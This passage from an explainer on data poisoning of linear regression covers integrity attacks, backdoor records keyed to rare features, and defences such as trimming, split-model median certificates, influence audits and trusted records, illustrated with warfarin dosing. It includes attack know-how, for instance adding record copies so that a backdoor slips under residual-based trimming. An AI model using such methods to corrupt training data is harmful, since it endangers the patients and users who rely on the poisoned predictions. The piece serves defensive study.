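A positive λ pushes the chosen coefficient towards zero, making its feature seem irrelevant, while a negative λ makes the coefficient larger. The objective is now a ratio of fourth-degree polynomials. They optimize it by solving a series of convex problems, and report that a short series is enough in practice to find the global optimum.

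Of the attacks on regression covered so far, this one comes closest to including the condition missing from the 2018 formula, but it preserves coefficients instead of predictions. An attack can preserve a coefficient and still change most predictions. In the five-record example, adding two copies of the record (0.75, 0.0625) changes the line from 0.25 + 0.5x to 0.25 + 0.219x. The constant stays exactly the same, but every prediction changes except the one at x = 0. Coefficients can also change a lot with little effect on predictions when two features are nearly identical, such as a patient's weight at two visits a day apart. An attacker could move much of the coefficient from one feature to the other, which would mislead a researcher who reads the coefficients but barely change any patient's dose.

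To protect predictions, the attacker would use M instead of the sum of squared coefficient changes. Li and colleagues' version suits an attacker who wants to deceive someone reading the model's coefficients. They also note that a manipulated coefficient can later act as a backdoor. If the attacker raises the weight on a feature they control, changing that feature in a new input will move the prediction more than it would have in the clean model.

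Their strongest attacker can add a rank-one matrix (a single column multiplied by a single row) to the whole table of feature values. If the budget is at least as large as the smallest singular value of X, which measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least, the attacker can make the chosen coefficient as extreme as they like. In the example, moving all five x values almost to 0.5 has this effect, because the records would then contain almost no information about the slope, and tiny differences between them could produce almost any value.

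### How often researchers test integrity attacks on regression

Few studies have tested these attacks on real regression data, and the 2018 experiments covered only availability attacks. As late as 2024, Simonov described backdoors in regression models as unexplored and said his was, to the best of his knowledge, the first on linear regression (*Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression*, master's thesis, Delft University of Technology).

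Simonov built triggers from automatically selected features and compared two selection methods. Choosing features by their correlations led to larger errors on triggered inputs than choosing them with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. He also tested the attack in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The error was higher on the poisoned region than on clean data in every case, but its size depended heavily on how many participants were malicious.

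The simplest integrity attack on a regression model poisons the training data to change the prediction for one chosen, ordinary case with no trigger. None of these experiments runs that attack and measures its effect on every other prediction. Image classifiers have had such tests for years. Peinemann and colleagues cite a 2018 attack that used one false record to target a specific test image and succeeded every time against transfer learning, where a developer adapts an already trained network to a new task. For linear regression, the precision limit gives the smallest possible side effects for any target, but none of these studies measures how close a practical attack gets to that limit on real data.

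## What defences does an integrity attack call for?

A defence against an integrity attack has to protect whichever predictions an attacker might target, and a low average error doesn't show that it does. TRIM's guarantee, for example, covers only (1 − α)n of the clean records, and the αn records it leaves out may be the ones the attacker wants to affect.

This could happen to the ten warfarin patients on a rare drug. Ten false records matching theirs, but with doses 40 mg too high, raised the drug's coefficient by 20 mg. Suppose the hospital has TRIM leave out ten of the 1,010 records. If TRIM leaves out the ten genuine patients on the drug, a coefficient 40 mg too high fits all ten false records exactly. The genuine doses scatter around their predictions by about 5 mg, so the loss is about 1% lower than on the clean data. Whether TRIM makes this choice depends on the random start and on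 those patients' residuals. If it does, the error in their doses doubles from 20 mg to 40 mg, and the guarantee still holds because it covers the other 990 patients.

A validation set may not reveal the damage either. Patients on the drug make up 1% of the total, so a random sample of 50, the size Jagielski and colleagues used for RONI, would include none of them about 60% of the time.

### Why trimming can keep a backdoor record

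In the two-feature example, the backdoor record and the five clean records all have residuals of zero, so a fair test of trimming needs some noise. If the clean responses are 0.29, 0.355, 0.46, 0.605 and 0.79 at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, least squares still gives y = 0.25 + 0.5x. The attacker adds the record with x = 1, z = 1 and response 0, and TRIM has to leave out one of the six records.

| Record left out | Fit to the other five | Total squared error |
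|---|---|---:|
| Backdoor record | 0.25 + 0.5x | 0.0056 |
| Genuine record at x = 0.5 | 0.26 + 0.5x − 0.76z | 0.0036 |
| Genuine record at x = 0 | 0.19 + 0.58x − 0.77z | 0.0016 |
| Genuine record at x = 1 | 0.27 + 0.42x − 0.69z | 0.0016 |

Leaving out the backdoor record gives the highest loss. For any line fitted to the clean records, some weight on z also fits the backdoor record exactly, so keeping that record adds nothing to the loss. Leaving out a clean record with residual e and leverage h lowers the total squared error by e²/(1 − h). Under ordinary least squares, the subset with the lowest loss therefore contains the backdoor record whenever any clean record has a nonzero residual.

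TRIM's rounds lead to the same result. If the random starting set includes the backdoor record, that record has a residual of zero in every fit, and TRIM never removes it. If the starting set omits the record, a standard solver leaves the weight on z at zero, so the record has a residual of −0.75 and TRIM keeps it out. The chance that the starting set omits it is one in six here, and one in 1,001 with 1,000 clean records. SEVER would also miss the record, because it multiplies each residual by the record's features, and this record's residual is zero.

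A ridge penalty can reverse this, because the weight on z now adds to the loss. Let g be the gap between the false response and the line. The learner chooses the weight v that minimises

(g − v)² + cv²,

which leaves the false record with a residual of gc/(1 + c) and adds g²c/(1 + c) to the loss. In the six-record example, leaving out the backdoor record gives the lowest loss once c exceeds about 0.011.

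TRIM may still fail to find that solution. With c = 0.625, TRIM ends up excluding the genuine record at x = 1 in all five starts that include the backdoor record. More clean data solves this problem. With 1,000 clean records, 200 at each position, the backdoor record has a residual of −0.29 and the genuine residuals are at most about 0.04 in size, so TRIM removes the backdoor record in the first round.

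The attacker can respond by setting z to 10 in the false record, which shrinks its residual to about −0.005, but a check on the range of each feature would catch that value. Or the attacker can add twelve copies with z = 1, which shrinks each residual to about −0.037, slightly smaller in magnitude than the largest genuine ones. A range check would not catch these copies, and the poisoning rate would still be only 1.2%.

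### A guarantee for each prediction

A pointwise certificate avoids the question of which records look suspicious. It proves that one given prediction stays within a stated range unless the attacker adds more than a stated number of records. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, gave what they believe are the first such certificates for regression that assume nothing about the distribution of the data or the type of model. The simplest version works as follows:

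1. Assign each training record to one of T groups, with T odd, using a fixed rule that depends only on that record.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Predict the median of the T predictions.

Suppose a hospital trains 25 models, and 18 of them predict a dose of at most 35 mg for a certain patient. The median is the 13th lowest prediction, so it is at most 35 mg. A poison record enters only one group, so it can corrupt only one model, at worst making that model's prediction enormous. After five poison records, at least 13 models still predict 35 mg or less, so the median is still at most 35 mg. A sixth could leave only 12, and the median might then exceed 35 mg.

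In general, if m models predict at most the threshold, the median stays at or below it against any

R = m − (T + 1)/2

poison records. The same reasoning gives a lower limit. If 20 of the 25 models predict at least 25 mg, the median stays at or above 25 mg against any seven poison records. The certificate for the whole range from 25 to 35 mg is the smaller number, five. With 25 models, R can never exceed 12.

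The certificate covers any record the attacker could invent, including one with extreme leverage, and any input that carries a trigger. A single backdoor record can affect only one model, and one unusual prediction has little effect on the median. But the groups must be completely separate. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not standardise the features in their split models by the mean and variance of the whole data set, because one false record could then have affected every model.

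The certificate still holds even if the hospital has to compute it on data that already contain poison, because it also covers deletions, and deleting the poison would turn the received data into the clean data. If the received data contain at most five poison records, the prediction that the same method would have made from clean data also lies between 25 and 35 mg. The certificate doesn't prove that the predicted dose is right, because the models could all be wrong for reasons unrelated to an attack.

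### What the guarantee costs

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on five regression data sets. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 15% of the true price, 3 °C of the true temperature or three years of the true life expectancy. A certified prediction had to stay that accurate against the stated number of poison records. The next table shows results for the simple split with the most groups they tried, and for a method based on similar records.

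| Data | Training records | Groups | Ordinary model accurate | Poison records | Certified, split models | Certified, similar records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| House prices, Ames | 2,600 | 251 | 90.4% | 20 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| House prices, Austin | 12,000 | 701 | 71.3% | 40 | 34.5% | 34.3% |
| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 1,001 | 73.6% | 150 | 56.0% | 14.8% |
| Temperature | 308,000 | 3,001 | 85.9% | 600 | 67.7% | 22.9% |
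| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 201 | 92.7% | 30 | 46.6% | 28.5% |

These attacks involve between 0.2% and 1.2% of the training records, far below the 20% in the 2018 experiments, but the certificates hold against every possible attack of that size.

More groups allow a larger R but leave each model with less data. On the Ames data, where each model was an ensemble of decision trees, the median of 25 models was accurate for 83.8% of houses without any attack, but the median of 251 models was accurate for only 63.4%. The diamond and temperature models used ridge regression and lost no accuracy, even with about 50 diamonds or 100 temperature records per group. Linear models may therefore suit this defence well if the data set is large enough. They also train quickly, with all 1,001 diamond models taking about four seconds on one processor core.

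The method in the last column predicts the median response of the k most similar training records. A poison record can push one genuine record out of this set, so the formula for R is the same with k in place of T. Hammoudeh and Lowd set k to about half the training set, which makes the prediction very hard to move but also very crude. Only 15.7% of diamond price predictions were certifiably accurate against even one poison record. On the Ames data, though, the method certified 40.1% of predictions against 80 poison records, while the split models certified 0.2%.

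Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried placing each record in several groups, which raised the certified share on the Ames data from 51.8% to 56.4% for 20 poison records. This makes computing the exact R NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so they limited each calculation to 20 minutes.

The basic certificate assumes that one poison record can ruin a model. A refinement tests this assumption by retraining each model without each of its records in turn. If all 18 models in the warfarin example stayed at or below 35 mg in every test, the attacker would need two deletions per model, and R would rise from 5 to 11. But the refined guarantee covers only deletions. Hammoudeh and Lowd's headline result, that up to half the predictions survive corruption of 1% of the training set, comes from this refinement, so it doesn't directly apply to an attacker who inserts records into clean data.

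Average accuracy also hides harm to small groups. If the hospital assigns the ten patients on the rare drug to 25 groups at random, only about eight of the models will be trained on data from anyone who takes it. The other 17 can't learn its effect, and the median will mostly reflect their predictions. If the drug really requires a dose 10 mg lower, these patients could get nearly 10 mg too much even without an attack, because splitting the data prevents a few records from changing their doses, whether those records are false or genuine.

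### Counting the records behind a result

An audit measures how exposed an existing model is without changing how the hospital trains it. One kind looks for the smallest number of records whose removal would overturn a result, such as the sign of a coefficient. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) introduced an approximation that avoids testing every combination. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the idea to biology, describes the procedure:

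1. Estimate how much the result would change without each record.
2. Sort the records by that estimate.
3. Add up the estimates, starting with the most influential record, until the total is large enough to overturn the result.

The five clean records on the line y = 0.25 + 0.5x and two copies of (1, 0) together give a slope of −0.045. The audit estimates that removing one copy would raise the slope by 0.124, enough to make it positive. The actual rise is 0.170, because the estimate ignores the record's leverage, but the audit's conclusion that one record out of seven determines the sign is still correct.

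Such a finding does not prove that anyone tampered with the data. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* reports that dropping less than 1% of a sample can often reverse the sign and statistical significance of an estimated effect, even when the estimate looks very precise. One example is a randomised trial in Oregon of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme. This sensitivity can occur without extreme outliers or a badly chosen model. A hospital that investigated every such result would often find only genuine records.

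The opposite finding would be more useful for security. If the hospital could prove that no ten records determine the sign, ten inserted records could not have reversed it. Sorting records by estimated influence can't prove this, because it might miss a more damaging combination. Daniel Freund and Samuel Hopkins stress the need for such lower bounds in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023). Checking every set of ten among 1,000 records would take more than 10²³ regressions, and they note that the problem is intractable in the worst case. They therefore designed algorithms to compute or approximate the answer for typical data, and tested them on regressions from economics and political science. Hopkins and a co-author returned to the problem in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024).

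The approximate audit can miss backdoors because it estimates a record's influence from its residual. In the two-feature example, the backdoor record's residual is zero, so its estimated effect on every coefficient is also zero, although removing it would eliminate the weight of −0.75 on z. Its leverage, computed with the record included, is 1, the highest possible value. An auditor who also lists the records with the highest leverage would find it.

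Another kind of audit counts altered responses instead of removed records. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how few training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits the changed labels and also misclassifies a chosen test case. In one example, changing two labels among thousands was enough to get a handwritten 0 classified as a 4. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so they compute upper and lower bounds.

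For ordinary least squares, the corresponding question is easy, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the training responses:

f(x_t) = Σ aᵢyᵢ, where aᵢ = x_t′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ.

An auditor can calculate how far changing each response within the permitted range could move the prediction, then add up the largest shifts. With the five clean records, the weights for a prediction at x = 1 are −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Changing the last response from 0.75 to 0 lowers the prediction by 0.45, more than any other single change. Changing the response at x = 0.75 to 0 as well lowers it by another 0.25. At worst, one altered response can lower the prediction from 0.75 to 0.30, and two can lower it to 0.05. This calculation gives an exact certificate without splitting the data, but it covers only changes to responses.

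### Trusted records

Audits show which records matter but not which ones are false. To find the false ones, a hospital could independently verify a few patients' records and compare the model's predictions with them. If the predictions don't match these trusted records, DUTI, the method in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (2018), finds and corrects errors in the training data that could explain the mismatch.

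This works only if the trusted records include cases that an attack would make the model get wrong. In the two-feature example, the poisoned model correctly predicts a trusted record with x = 1, z = 0 and response 0.75, but has an error of 0.75 on one with the same x and response but z = 1. To detect a backdoor, the hospital would therefore need to verify a case that happens to contain the attacker's trigger.

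A known group is easier to protect. If 1% of patients take the rare drug, 100 trusted patients chosen at random would include nobody on it about 37% of the time. The hospital could instead choose several patients on the drug to verify, since DUTI doesn't require a random sample. It could do the same for other groups that an attacker might target, such as patients over 85, although this takes work and can't cover every group.

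A disagreement can also arise when no responses have been poisoned. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* gives the examples of a linear model fitted to a curved relationship and a trusted case in a region with little training data. An automatic correction could then alter genuine responses, so an expert should review the proposed changes before they are applied. The method can handle training sets of a few thousand records and has no theoretical guarantee of effectiveness.

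### Rare features and the origin of the data

To defend against attacks that use rare features, such as the one-record backdoor of Peinemann and colleagues, a defender could start by counting the records in which each feature is non-zero. In the two-feature example, only one record has a non-zero z. The hospital could verify that record, or remove the backdoor completely by dropping z from the model.

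Counting non-zero values one column at a time can miss a false record that stands out only in a combination of features, such as a large difference between a patient's nearly identical weights on consecutive days. Peinemann and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for normally distributed data, a backdoor works best in the direction where the data vary least. High leverage is a good warning sign because it reflects unusual combinations as well as unusual values. The hospital can run the same check on new patients and refer those with very high leverage to a doctor.

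Genuine rare cases also have high leverage, so this check will flag the only patient on a certain drug along with any false record. Deleting every flagged record would leave the model with no data on the drug. A record's source can help separate genuine records from false ones. Ten patients on the drug from eight hospitals are better evidence than ten from a single new contributor.

Knowing who contributed each record can also strengthen the pointwise certificate. If the hospital puts all of a contributor's records in the same group, instead of assigning records individually, each dishonest contributor can corrupt only one of the 25 models, however many records they submit. The certificate of five then means that the prediction stays in range even if any five of the 59 contributors to the warfarin data are dishonest. This holds only if an attacker can't submit records under many identities.

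The shared weaknesses that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe make sensors harder to group this way. One group per supplier would be the safe choice, but with only three suppliers, the median could withstand the corruption of just one, and only when all three models made very similar predictions.

### Where the defences overlap

A defence against integrity attacks also gives some protection against availability attacks. On the Ames data, at least 51.8% of the test predictions stay within 15% of the true price under any attack with up to 20 poison records, because each of them is certified against every such attack. But this guarantee does not limit the MSE, since the remaining predictions could be wrong by any amount.

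A defence that limits changes to the coefficients would protect against both kinds of attack. Let Δ be the difference between the poisoned and clean coefficients, including the constant, and suppose that its length is at most ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prediction for any input x changes by at most

|x′Δ| ≤ ε‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input's feature list, with the 1 for the constant included. The mean squared change is then at most ε² times the average of ‖x‖². If ε is 0.01, for example, a prediction for an input of length 3 can change by at most 0.03, whether or not the attacker chose it as a target. An attacker who can set features freely at the time of use can still cause large errors with a very long input.

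The difficulty is in proving a small ε. If poisoning changes the clean predictions by a mean square of M, and s² is the smallest eigenvalue of X′X/n, then

‖Δ‖ ≤ √M/s.

In the five-record example, s is about 0.31. An attack that typically changes predictions by 0.01 can therefore move the coefficients by at most 0.032, and the prediction at x = 1 by at most 0.045. The precision limit is tighter at that point, at 0.017, but the coefficient bound covers all inputs at once. Adding a feature that is zero in every clean record makes s zero and removes the bound, so a small average change cannot rule out a backdoor.

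Any guarantee on the coefficients must therefore assume that the clean data vary enough in every direction. Published methods usually assume more, such as that the responses follow a linear model with normally distributed noise. Hammoudeh and Lowd object that such assumptions rarely hold and are hard to verify. Removing features with too few supporting records would at least make the assumption about variation more plausible, but it would also discard those features' real effects.

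| Defence | What it protects | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Average error on most clean records | Known number of poison records, with large residuals | May discard genuine records from small groups |
| Median of split models | Each certified prediction | At most R poison records, or R dishonest contributors if grouped by origin | Lower accuracy when data are scarce, especially for rare cases |
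| Record-removal audit | No prediction directly, but it identifies fragile results | Someone investigates the records it lists | False alarms; quick estimates can miss backdoors |
| DUTI | Cases similar to the trusted records | Verified records that an attack would contradict | Verification work |
| Rare-feature and leverage checks | Inputs with features that few records support | Clean records don't share the attacker's feature | False alarms, or loss of genuine rare features |
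| Bound on coefficient error | Every prediction, in proportion to the input's length | Enough variation in every direction, and often a particular distribution | No guarantee if the assumptions fail |
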